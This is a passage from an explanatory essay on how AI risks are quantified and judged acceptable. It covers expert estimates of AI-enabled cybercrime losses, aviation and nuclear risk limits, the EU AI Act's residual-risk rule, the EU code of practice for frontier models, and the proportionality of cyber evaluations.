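The researchers gave each expert equal weight, which affects the answer even though it sounds neutral. If one expert thinks AI adds €1 million a year to losses and another thinks it adds €21 million, the ordinary average is €11 million. The geometric mean, which statisticians often use for figures that differ by large factors, is about €4.6 million.

### Which numbers are facts and which are choices

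The number of attempted attacks, the success rate and the loss per successful attack are factual matters. They are hard to measure because criminals don't publish their failures and companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Better data would improve these estimates, but it would not settle some of the other choices involved in estimating the risk.

The researchers had to choose which scenarios to include, and they favoured attacks that have been common in the past. That makes sense if the aim is to estimate next year's losses, but someone who worries most about attacks that nobody has yet attempted would want a different list.

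The researchers measured harm in dollars for simplicity, but acknowledged that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths. Suppose an attack costs a hospital €200,000 and delays treatment, and a patient dies as a result. Unless someone puts a price on the death, the attack counts the same as one that costs a shoe shop €200,000. If they value a life at €4 million, the hospital attack counts as much as 21 such attacks on shoe shops.

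Expected loss can also be the same for many small harms as for one rare disaster. In the earlier example, AI caused ten more successful attacks a year and added €2 million to the expected loss. An AI model that instead created a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a €2 billion power cut would add the same amount. A government might reasonably worry much more about the power cut. Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a certain amount. They also think rare, extreme losses need separate modelling, because experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

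Adding up losses also hides who bears them. Ten family businesses that lose €200,000 each count the same as one multinational that loses €2 million, although some of the families may lose their livelihoods. The total would be the same if none of the victims had ever used the AI model or benefited from it.

Other assumptions are about facts, but they can change the result just as much. The risk models leave out the link between the success rate and the number of attempts, although more criminals would probably try an attack that worked more often. If the rise to 3% led to another 500 attempts, the expected loss would be €9 million instead of €6 million. The models also leave out changes in defences. If defenders used AI to push the success rate back down to 2%, and the number of attempts stayed at 1,000, the loss would return to €4 million.

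The researchers also assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, because determined attackers often could in 2025. Their figures therefore describe what a model could add to the risk without effective safeguards. A company deciding whether to release a well-protected model would need to estimate how well its safeguards work.

### Errors that people can find, and precision that isn't there

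The best argument for using numbers is that they make mistakes easier to find. The researchers could trace the apparent fall in risk to narrow ranges because they had recorded every input. To test a specialist who was reviewing a baseline, they also secretly changed three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them. The specialist objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but nobody could run this test on a report that only called the risk "low".

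Numerical predictions are also easier to refute than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model implies a tenfold rise in damage and damage does not rise, the modellers should review it. They admit it will often be hard to tell which changes in crime AI has caused, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly.

A risk model can reveal a weakness that people have overlooked even if its overall estimate is unreliable, as a precedent from nuclear safety shows. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission withdrew its support for parts of it in 1979. But the study had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults, and the accident at Three Mile Island later that year began with such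 a fault.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) report checkable forecasts about worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the powerful tools such worms need. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. After the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos became known in 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both forecasts now "appear conservative".

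They estimated that if companies released AI of this kind without safeguards, it would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm attack. They advise readers to treat their figures as rough orders of magnitude. That is honest, but a regulator with a limit of $5 billion could not use the estimate to decide whether the risk was too high.

Long calculations make false precision worse because errors can compound. If each of ten numbers is 20% too high, their product is about six times too high. A reader who sees only "€6.2 million" may trust it more than the underlying guesses justify. Murray and colleagues call their own results illustrative and recommend against using the exact figures to make decisions yet.

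In an online discussion of the method, one critic suggested asking experts directly for the total damage instead. Krys, who worked on the cyber models, replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that breaking up the problem makes disagreements visible. The critic answered that if experts agree about the parts but not the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts, and the organisers have made that choice for them. This is a strong objection, and it resembles Douglas's objection to Jeffrey.

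Halstead and Righetti used both approaches. The median experts, the median superforecasters and the two researchers broadly agreed on the size of the total risk, but individuals differed widely on some parts of the estimate, such as how willing governments would be to launch these attacks. This agreement is some reason to trust the total, although people can reach similar totals by making different mistakes that cancel out.

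### Why aviation and nuclear regulators can use numerical limits

Even a perfect estimate would not show whether an extra €2 million a year is acceptable. Murray and colleagues explain how to convert a general risk limit into limits for particular scenarios, but someone else has to choose the general limit.

The American aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration based its criteria on the history of accidents, according to its 1988 guidance. The usual derivation starts from about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with faults in aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. Regulators thought new designs should be no worse, so they aimed for at most one accident from system faults in ten million hours. They then assumed a large aircraft has 100 possible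 failures that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the permitted rate equally between them gives one in a billion hours for each, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains.

The accident rate was a fact, but the figure of 100 was arbitrary, and the decision that new aircraft need only match the old ones was a value judgement. Counting accidents per hour of flight was also a value judgement. At one accident in ten million hours, airlines that fly 50 million hours a year can expect five accidents from system faults. If they double their flying, they can expect ten, even though every aircraft still meets the limit.

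Engineers can nevertheless apply the limit consistently. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) includes a method for calculating the average probability of failure per flight-hour and a list of accepted probabilities for environmental and flight conditions, so two engineers can start from the same figures. The agency also standardised its safety criteria across aircraft systems in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Manufacturers can build a record of failures by testing parts until they fail and from decades of flights by similar aircraft. AI developers have no comparable record, and the attackers they worry about change their methods.

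British nuclear regulators set two limits on the yearly risk of death, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses numerical targets in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Its approach builds on a 2001 Health and Safety Executive document on which risks are tolerable, and ONR says it also takes wider factors into account. So the limits depend on a public body's judgement about what risks society should accept in return for an activity's benefits.

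These criteria are also less rigid than they look. Some limits on radiation doses are law, but Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* reports that regulators renamed the other criteria "targets", which operators should meet as far as is reasonably practicable. British law also requires operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", according to ONR. If a reactor's risk is 1 in 50,000 a year, which is between the two limits, the operator has to consider further improvements, and someone has to judge whether each is worth its cost.

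The British system is fairly consistent because the operator argues its case and a separate inspectorate decides whether the case is good enough, as HSE describes. Applicants know the targets in advance. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results*, for instance, compares a planned reactor's calculated risks with those targets. When ONR wanted to revise its principles in 2026, it published a draft edition for consultation.

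A public body could set a limit for AI in the same way, but it could not yet apply the limit as reliably. Suppose the limit was €1 million a year in extra losses from cyberattacks. If human experts estimated that a model would add €2 million and simulated experts estimated €200,000, the model would fail or pass depending on which group the company had asked. The public body could reduce this problem by choosing the experts and the method itself, as aviation regulators set their accepted probabilities. That would make the assessment more procedurally objective, though it would not make the estimates more accurate.

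A numerical limit would also leave out harms that nobody knows how to measure, which has the same effect as valuing them at zero. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for bias or for AI's effects on jobs, and many risks to fundamental rights are at least as hard to convert into a yearly loss.

The FAA has dealt with a similar difficulty. It cannot work out the probability of every situation in which passengers might have to evacuate an aircraft, so it exempts some evacuation equipment from the usual probability requirements. Instead, manufacturers must include particular design features or show that the equipment is reliable.

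## The EU AI Act's rule that remaining risk must be judged acceptable

The European Union's AI Act covers harms that are even harder to count than cyberattacks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and sets no numerical limit on them. Under Article 9, a company that sells a high-risk AI system must reduce the risks and then ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

### How the Act sorts AI systems

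The Act defines risk, much as engineers do, by the probability and severity of harm. It has four main classes:

- Some practices are illegal, including social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, reading employees' emotions.
- High-risk systems are legal if their providers meet a long list of requirements. Some are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. Others appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and the courts.
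- Chatbots and systems that generate content mainly carry duties of transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.
- All other systems have no binding duties of this kind.

General-purpose models have separate rules.

Legislators defined these classes in advance, but companies still make some of the classification decisions. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system listed in Annex III can remove it from the high-risk class if the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk of harm. This might apply to a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, or that prepares material for a person to assess. The provider must document its reasons, and it cannot exempt a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work.

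*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) points out that any boundary for the high-risk class involves a choice between two errors. A wide class burdens companies whose systems are harmless, and a narrow one leaves people exposed to harmful systems. A provider that uses Article 6(3) makes this choice for its own product, and saves money if it decides the product is harmless.

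### Which duties apply now

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, days before they were due to start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The delay covers both Article 6(3) and Article 9, so neither yet binds the provider of a recruitment tool.

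Other parts of the Act already apply, including the original bans (since February 2025) and most of the transparency duties (since August 2026). Two new bans, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if the provider significantly changes its design afterwards. A private employer's recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps its design might therefore never have to meet Article 9.

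Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed those requirements. The second point is fair for Article 9, because its wording did not change.

### What Article 9 requires, and who judges

The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current text. The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, with four steps:

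1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in data gathered after the launch.
4. Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks found in the first step.

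The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, where appropriate, training. After this, both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be judged acceptable.

The phrase "is judged to be acceptable" does not specify who judges. In practice the provider does, and it usually checks its own compliance too. Private firms called notified bodies check some high-risk systems, but not recruitment tools. National authorities mainly step in once a product is on the market. They can investigate it, order corrections or have it withdrawn, and members of the public can complain to them.

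### One recruitment tool and two conscientious providers

Suppose companies A and B have each developed the same tool, which ranks job applicants from their CVs and recommends whom to interview. Both want to obey the law and treat applicants well.

The two companies may first disagree about whether Article 9 applies. The ranking tool profiles people, so it is certainly high-risk. But both companies also sell a simpler program that copies qualifications from CVs into a table. A regards this as a preparatory task and uses Article 6(3) to exempt it from the high-risk class. B worries that the program will drop unfamiliar foreign qualifications and keep people from getting jobs, so it treats the program as high-risk.

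Both then list the ranking tool's risks, including discrimination by sex, age, ethnicity and disability. B adds that the tool might infer a pregnancy from a gap in employment, and that if hundreds of employers buy it, they could all reject the same people. A considered that last risk but left it out, because Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and A thinks it can't control how many employers use similar tools. B thinks it could reduce the risk by varying the rankings between customers.

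They also disagree about foreseeable misuse. The tool is meant for hiring office workers, but an employer might use it to hire drivers. A's contracts forbid this and no customer has tried it, so A leaves it out of the risk assessment. B expects someone to try it sooner or later, and tests the tool on drivers' CVs.

Next they estimate probabilities. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 10,000 because it treats a long illness as a lack of experience, and it handles 500,000 applications a year. A reports a probability of 0.01% per application. B reports that the error is almost certain to happen during the year, with about 50 cases expected. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* identifies this ambiguity in the legal definition, which does not specify which event's probability matters. Estimates can also differ when faults are rare. If the tool makes no mistakes on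 200 CVs from blind applicants, A might estimate the error rate at zero, while B uses the upper limit at 95% confidence, about 1.5%. A's method would also let a less honest company report a lower risk by testing fewer CVs, since it treats unobserved harms as impossible.

The definition of risk also leaves open how to combine probability with severity. Suppose one fault ranks 5% of applicants slightly too low, with a severity of 1, and another shuts 0.01% of applicants out of a whole profession, with a severity of 100. One developer multiplies probability by severity, gets 0.05 for the first fault and 0.01 for the second, and works on the first. Another deals with the most severe harms first, however rare, and works on the second.

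Providers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A company therefore can't set its pass mark after seeing the results, but it still chooses both the metric and the mark. Suppose the tool recommends 30% of the men and 25% of the women from equally qualified groups, so the women's rate is 83% of the men's. If A had set its minimum at 80% and B at 90%, the tool would pass A's test and fail B's. A and B could also have chosen different metrics, which can conflict as they did in the COMPAS case.

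Engineers find a change that raises the women's relative rate to 93% but lowers the number of suitable candidates the tool finds from 70 in every 100 to 66. B makes the change because it is technically feasible. A points out that the same article calls for "an appropriate balance" between the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, and leaves the tool alone.

Finally, each company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Company A compares the tool with human recruiters, who had recommended women at 75% of the men's rate, and accepts the risk because the tool is an improvement. Company B thinks women are entitled to the same chance as men, whatever recruiters did before, and accepts only the changed version. Neither company has a legal formula for combining the remaining risks of discrimination and lost privacy into an overall verdict.

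More testing would settle some of these differences, such as the error rate for blind applicants, but not whether the minimum should be 80% or 90%. The companies' freedom has limits, because an employer that uses A's version may still break discrimination law, and an authority may later reject A's reasoning. But an authority would probably find it easier to act against a company that had skipped a step than against one that had followed every step and set a different threshold for acceptable risk.

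### Normative ambiguity

Companies A and B differ partly because a right can have several legitimate meanings. This normative ambiguity also affected the COMPAS dispute, and Orwat and colleagues examine it in four values.

The first is human dignity. German and European lawyers often explain it with the "object formula", which forbids treating people as mere objects for other people's ends. A recruitment tool scores applicants using statistics about others, so they might reasonably feel reduced to a number. But employers sorted CVs quickly long before such tools existed, and nobody has turned the formula into criteria that a developer could test. For example, it is unclear whether a person would only need to look at each rejection or would also have to consider the applicant's circumstances and explain the decision. Dignity is also supposed to be inviolable, so it is hard to see what an "acceptable"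 level of violation would be.

On one interpretation, **privacy** means control over personal data, so the provider should concentrate on consent and on letting people correct their records. On another, it protects people's freedom to develop their own identity, and the provider would also have to consider whether applicants censor themselves online for fear of what an algorithm will infer. Common privacy metrics measure how hard it is to identify someone in a dataset. A tool could do well on them and still draw intrusive conclusions about applicants' personalities.

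Ideas of fairness vary with the setting. Orwat and colleagues note that equality of opportunity has become especially important in work and education, and equal political status in democratic processes. Even within medicine, a hospital manager may need to compare groups of patients, while a doctor should consider each patient individually.

The **common good** is the vaguest of the four. It might include public trust, solidarity, or a fair distribution of AI's risks and benefits. The researchers doubt that the Act protects it, and companies that assess products one at a time are unlikely to notice harms that build up across many products.

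Because of these ambiguities, someone must decide which risks to include, which meaning of each right to use, whether to express it as a number, how to settle conflicts between rights, and how much risk to accept. Orwat and colleagues object most to the provider making these decisions. When a court considers limiting a right, it asks whether the aim is legitimate, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefit justifies the interference. A provider may instead weigh applicants' rights against its own profits. It also has little reason to ask whether employers should use such a tool at all.

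The researchers conclude that providers' risk assessments are subjective trade-offs made in the providers' private interests, not objective scientific work. This criticism is much stronger for the choice of metric and the verdict on residual risk than for the measurement itself, and it goes too far if it applies to every part of an assessment. Companies A and B would get the same 83% from the same applicants, and an outsider could check that figure.

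Orwat and colleagues also contrast rights with environmental and workplace hazards, where knowing the effects of different doses can help regulators set limits. This is a difference of degree, because American chemical regulators still had to decide how many cancer cases were too many.

### "As far as possible" or as far as is reasonable

The EU institutions disagreed about how much providers should have to do. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared their drafts during negotiations, so its criticisms concern wording that later changed.

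The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Engineers can nearly always add another safeguard, so a provider that took these words literally would never finish, although the wording seems to avoid the need to weigh safety against money.

Makers of medical devices had already faced this problem. In 2010 the Commission objected to an industry standard that let manufacturers consider costs, and the standards body then clarified that European law did not allow economic considerations. The firms that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Companies still made value judgements but now had a reason to hide them, and some consultants advised clients who wanted to consider costs to "create a separate document for that purpose".

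In practice, certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this close to circular, because the state of the art may just be what leading companies currently do. They cite Google's 2023 announcement that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in AI, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI. If industry practice sets the standard, a commercial decision like that could lower it for everyone.

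They preferred the European Parliament's draft, under which residual risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Lawyers have long experience with reasonableness from negligence cases, in which courts consider how likely and severe the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how far it would make the activity less useful. A speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour, for example, would prevent accidents but make driving much less useful.

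Suppose an extra check on the recruitment tool would cost €150,000 a year and prevent ten wrongful rejections, and the company values the harm of each at €10,000. The check would fail a simple cost-benefit test, because it costs more than the €100,000 of harm it prevents. "As far as possible", read literally, would require the check even at €5 million. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest a rule between the two, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, which resembles the one for British nuclear plants, a company can refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The company in this example would probably have to pay for the check.

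A reasonableness test can also be stricter than a feasibility test. If a company has done everything feasible but its product's dangers still outweigh its benefits, the reasonableness test would keep the product off the market.

However, someone had to choose the €10,000 figure, and a company that pays for the precautions has an interest in choosing a low one. Even judges, who have the authority to make such comparisons, find them hard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accepted that this is a serious problem. They wanted companies to be cautious when uncertain, regulators to give detailed guidance, and people affected by the systems to have a say.

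The final Act is a compromise between Parliament's and the Council's wording. Providers must reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible", which was Parliament's phrase, but need to address only risks that they can "reasonably" mitigate, a limit that came from the Council. The word "reasonably" no longer appears before "judged to be acceptable", and the article no longer includes Parliament's reference to consulting experts and outside stakeholders. The article therefore gives no express test for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* proposes linking acceptable residual risk to the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule. That interpretation is plausible, but the article's wording does not require it.

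### The case for and against vague rules

A vague rule gives developers more discretion because they can defend more than one outcome under it. If the Act required recruitment tools to recommend women at no less than 90% of the rate for men, A would have to change its tool. Under the actual rule, A and B can both argue that they have complied.

As a result, a job applicant's protection under Article 9 may depend on which supplier the employer chose, and on that supplier's budget and willingness to take risks, even though everyone in the EU has the same fundamental rights. This also harms companies, since one that honestly believes it has complied can find out years later that an authority disagrees. A less conscientious company can search for the interpretation that gives the lowest risk, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* calls "risk hacking".

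But precise rules would also have drawbacks. Annex III covers uses as different as exam grading and border control, and no single measure of error suits them all. Doctors usually worry most about missing a disease, and criminal courts about convicting the innocent. Orwat and colleagues themselves warn that a single legal definition of fairness would impose one idea of justice on every part of society.

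A flexibly worded rule can also become stricter as technology improves. Suppose legislators had fixed the minimum for women at 80%, and a few years later engineers could easily achieve 95%. A company could still comply with the fixed rule at 80%, but a duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible would require it to do better.

These are good reasons for a rule that varies between uses and changes over time, but not for letting the company selling the product decide what the rule means. A public body could set different limits for recruitment and medicine and revise them every few years, much as the Red Book committee wanted agencies to publish default assumptions. A public body would be slower than a company and might know less about the product. Orwat and colleagues think the important choices should go through democratic processes that include the people affected, before lawmakers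 leave the remaining tasks to companies.

### Standards, guidance and proposed methods

The Act relies mainly on harmonised standards to make its requirements more precise. European standards organisations write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

A standard that only required providers to list hazards, document their decisions and review them every year would leave much of the discretion in place. It would hardly affect the disagreement between A and B, since both already do these things. If the standard fixed the metric and the minimum, it would settle that part of the disagreement, but a committee would have made the value judgement. Orwat and colleagues object that the standards organisations are private, face little democratic or judicial control, and have little experience with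 fundamental rights. Companies can also afford to send more people to meetings than charities can. The Commission has asked the organisations to involve civil society and experts on rights, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino welcomed as a start.

If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications". That would put a public institution in charge, but how democratic the process would be depends on whom the Commission consults.

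The Commission can also issue guidelines, including on when Article 6(3) applies. These could help with cases like the program that copies qualifications from CVs. But according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk*, published in August 2026, neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines contained a specific method for calculating risk.

The Omnibus did clarify the term "safety component", which decides whether some AI in regulated products is high-risk. A safety component must now have the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property, which excludes features that serve only convenience or efficiency. This makes the high-risk class easier to apply, but the purpose is "determined by the provider", so companies keep some influence over whether their AI falls into it.

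*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* proposes a fuller method in two steps. The assessor first weighs the possible harm to people's rights against the purpose of the system, and then weighs the resulting risk against the burden of regulating it. Severity comes before probability, so an extremely serious violation would not be treated as minor just because it was rare. This fits the structure of the Act, which bans some practices regardless of how often they cause harm.

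Many lawyers doubt that anyone can measure harm to a right. The Commission wrote in its impact assessment that it could not quantify such effects, at least in money. The paper argues that courts already judge how serious an interference is, and sometimes assign it a monetary value. In one case, an EU court awarded a person €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred their data abroad. Where money is an unsuitable measure, assessors could rank harms from low to very high, using past court judgments as a guide.

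Rankings would make assessments more consistent, but they would not show how many lesser harms are as bad as one serious harm, such as how many of the chatbot's needless appointments are as bad as one missed emergency. The two steps also take into account the system's benefits and the cost of compliance, and a provider doing its own weighing could exaggerate both. The paper recognises that the choice of method is political and warns against leaving it to providers and deployers.

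Its most practical suggestion is that assessors estimate probability under several interpretations instead of choosing one. Company A would then have to report the 50 wrongful rejections a year as well as the 0.01% chance per application. For blind applicants, it would have to report the 1.5% upper limit as well as the estimate of zero. Like Betz's hedged findings, these figures would be useful to readers with different values. A and B could still set different limits on acceptable risk, but an inspector who compared their files would see that the companies agreed about what the tool does.

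## The EU code of practice for the most capable models

The AI Act's rules for recruitment tools do not start until December 2027, but since August 2025 Article 55 has required the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate "systemic risk". Like Article 9, Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes in much more detail how a company should decide this.

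### What counts as a systemic risk

A risk is systemic under the Act if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant impact on the EU market. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission explains that the Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

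An inspector with the training records could check that number, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They ask the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures of capability.

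The definition also depends on how capable other models are. Taken literally, it implies that a model able to help terrorists build a weapon would stop posing a systemic risk once newer models overtook it, although it would be as useful to terrorists as before.

Companies that sign the code agree to look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and threats to public mental health and non-human welfare. This range is far wider than that of the companies' own safety policies, but each company decides which of these risks its model poses on a systemic scale.

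The Commission requires providers to address a list of large-scale harms. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the list includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A provider therefore can't drop manipulation from its assessment the way OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

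### From risk tiers to a release decision

The company first defines risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers are described mainly by what a model can do, much like the capability thresholds in existing company policies. They must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a company whose model had passed its highest tier would have no rule for what to do next. For risks outside the compulsory list, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

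Next, the company has to explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. The code provides no independent standard for this justification. Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, so the definition just refers back to the company's own criteria. The code also has no formula for combining, say, a risk of cyberattacks with a risk of manipulation into an overall risk.

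The company then adds a safety margin, which has to allow for improvements in the model after the tests, for tests that underestimate what the model can do, and for safeguards that people might get around. Suppose a model reaches a company's tier for cyberattacks if it completes 50% of a set of realistic break-ins, and the company's new model completes 42%. In the past, the company's tests have underestimated its models by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the company wants to be 80% sure that the margin covers them, it needs to add about 7.5 points, which puts the model just below the tier, at 49.5%. To be 95% sure, it needs to add about 10 points, and the model reaches the tier.

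The code requires companies to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which is a factual matter. But it requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so the company still chooses between 80% and 95%. Rudner described this choice in 1953, and companies now make it at a fixed point in a legal procedure.

The company decides whether the risk is acceptable with the margin included. It must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may use words or numbers. One company could report that a risk is "moderate", while another with the same evidence reports a 1–2% chance of €1 billion to €5 billion in damage. An official could compare only the second estimate with a numerical limit.

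Finally, the company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it has to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

The rule on proceeding has no exception for a model whose benefits seem to outweigh its risks, or for a company whose rivals are less careful. On paper, this makes it stricter than Anthropic's current policy. But each company writes its own acceptance criteria and could try to build a comparison with benefits into them. The code uses marginal risk in one place. A company need not meet the code's security commitments for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

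### Limits fixed in advance

The code is much more exact about timing and paperwork than about the level of risk. A company must approve its framework, the document that contains its tiers, at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. Within five business days of approval, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also review the framework at least once a year and record how and why it made each change.

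By the time of the launch, the company also owes the AI Office a report on the model. The report has to include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outsiders;
- the relevant test results, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each test.

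If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still submit the justification on time. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

The code also gives some protection to outside evaluators who study a model after its launch. The company's disclosure procedure must not let it delay their findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. METR's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, gave the company a veto.

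The best argument for these rules is that they make it harder to move a limit just before a launch. If a company has set its tier at 50% and the new model scores 55%, it can't quietly raise the limit to 60%. It would have to date the change and explain it to a regulator who has the old version. Anthropic weakened one of its security requirements eight days before releasing its first model subject to those requirements, and a regulator with the power to ask questions could have pressed it about the timing.

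However, a limit fixed in advance can still be a poor one. A company could set the tier at 80% from the start. It also has some idea of which limits will be inconvenient when it chooses, because the code requires it to estimate when its models will reach the next tier.

The code may also leave a gap in timing, because it has no separate waiting period for changes to an existing framework. On a lenient reading, a company could raise a tier on Monday, launch on Wednesday and notify the AI Office the following Monday. A waiting period for changes that weaken the framework would close this gap without delaying changes that strengthen it.

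The code also requires "state of the art" methods for testing models and estimating risk. It defines these as methods that go beyond what providers accept as best practice, which makes the phrase less circular than it was for medical devices. But a company with excellent methods still has to choose its tiers. METR (2025) has published a free framework template, drawn mainly from the code, with example wording and placeholders for the company to fill in.

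### How much testing a regulator can demand

A company and a regulator may also disagree about how many tests a model needs. Under EU law's principle of proportionality, what a regulator demands must be suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) try to apply this principle to tests of AI models. The group includes staff of the AI Office and researchers from SaferAI, METR and several universities, all writing in a personal capacity.

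Their example is a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three ways of testing for this ability:

| Test | What it involves | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Testers plant flaws and show the model which section of code to examine | Low |
| BountyBench | A wider range of tasks, closer to the work of security professionals | Higher, with several systems to set up |
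| CyberGym | The largest and most varied set of flaws, which gives firmer statistics | Apparently the highest |

A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, able to detect changes in ability, specific to the danger and sound as a measurement. The researchers think all three methods can meet this standard, although none covers every type of cyberattack.

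A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. A regulator could not insist on a fourth test that was more burdensome than BountyBench and less informative. This step does not rule out any of the three methods, because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others provides with less of a burden.

Even comparing information can require a value judgement. One test may be more realistic while another has more reliable statistics. Mougan and colleagues say that when the evidence is incomplete, someone has to judge whether the remaining difference matters for the risk in question.

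The last step, balancing, is to weigh the information from a test against its burden. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a less demanding test and moving to more demanding ones if the model does well. A model that fails HonestCyberEval even after testers have shown it where to look is unlikely to succeed against real software, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger. For a model like Astra, which OpenAI already rates as Critical for cyberattacks, the less demanding test would add little information, so the choice would be between the more demanding ones.

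Suppose running CyberGym would cost a company €300,000 more than running BountyBench and would have a 1% chance of revealing a danger BountyBench would miss. The extra expense is worthwhile if missing that danger would do more than €30 million of harm. The cost and the 1% are factual estimates, but putting a figure on the harm is partly a value judgement. The legal test is looser than this calculation, because it rules out only burdens that clearly outweigh the benefit.

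The burden also depends on the company's size and on how much of the difficulty it caused itself. For example, a company that has scheduled a launch for next week would presumably have a weak case that a two-week test is too burdensome.

Mougan and colleagues argue that the lack of methods for deciding when a test is proportionate leaves regulators with little guidance, "expanding the scope for normative judgment". They want researchers to report the burden of each test as well as its value, and to work out when two tests are equally informative. Better methods would leave fewer choices to judgement, but Mougan and colleagues conclude that the final choice between the three tests still requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

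That is a significant concession from a group that includes the regulator's own staff. But a public body would make this judgement, and EU courts give regulators some discretion over complex technical assessments. The article concerns how much testing a company should have to do, and does not propose a limit on how much risk the company may accept afterwards.

### California's numerical definition

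California settled part of that question by setting numerical thresholds in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in damage.

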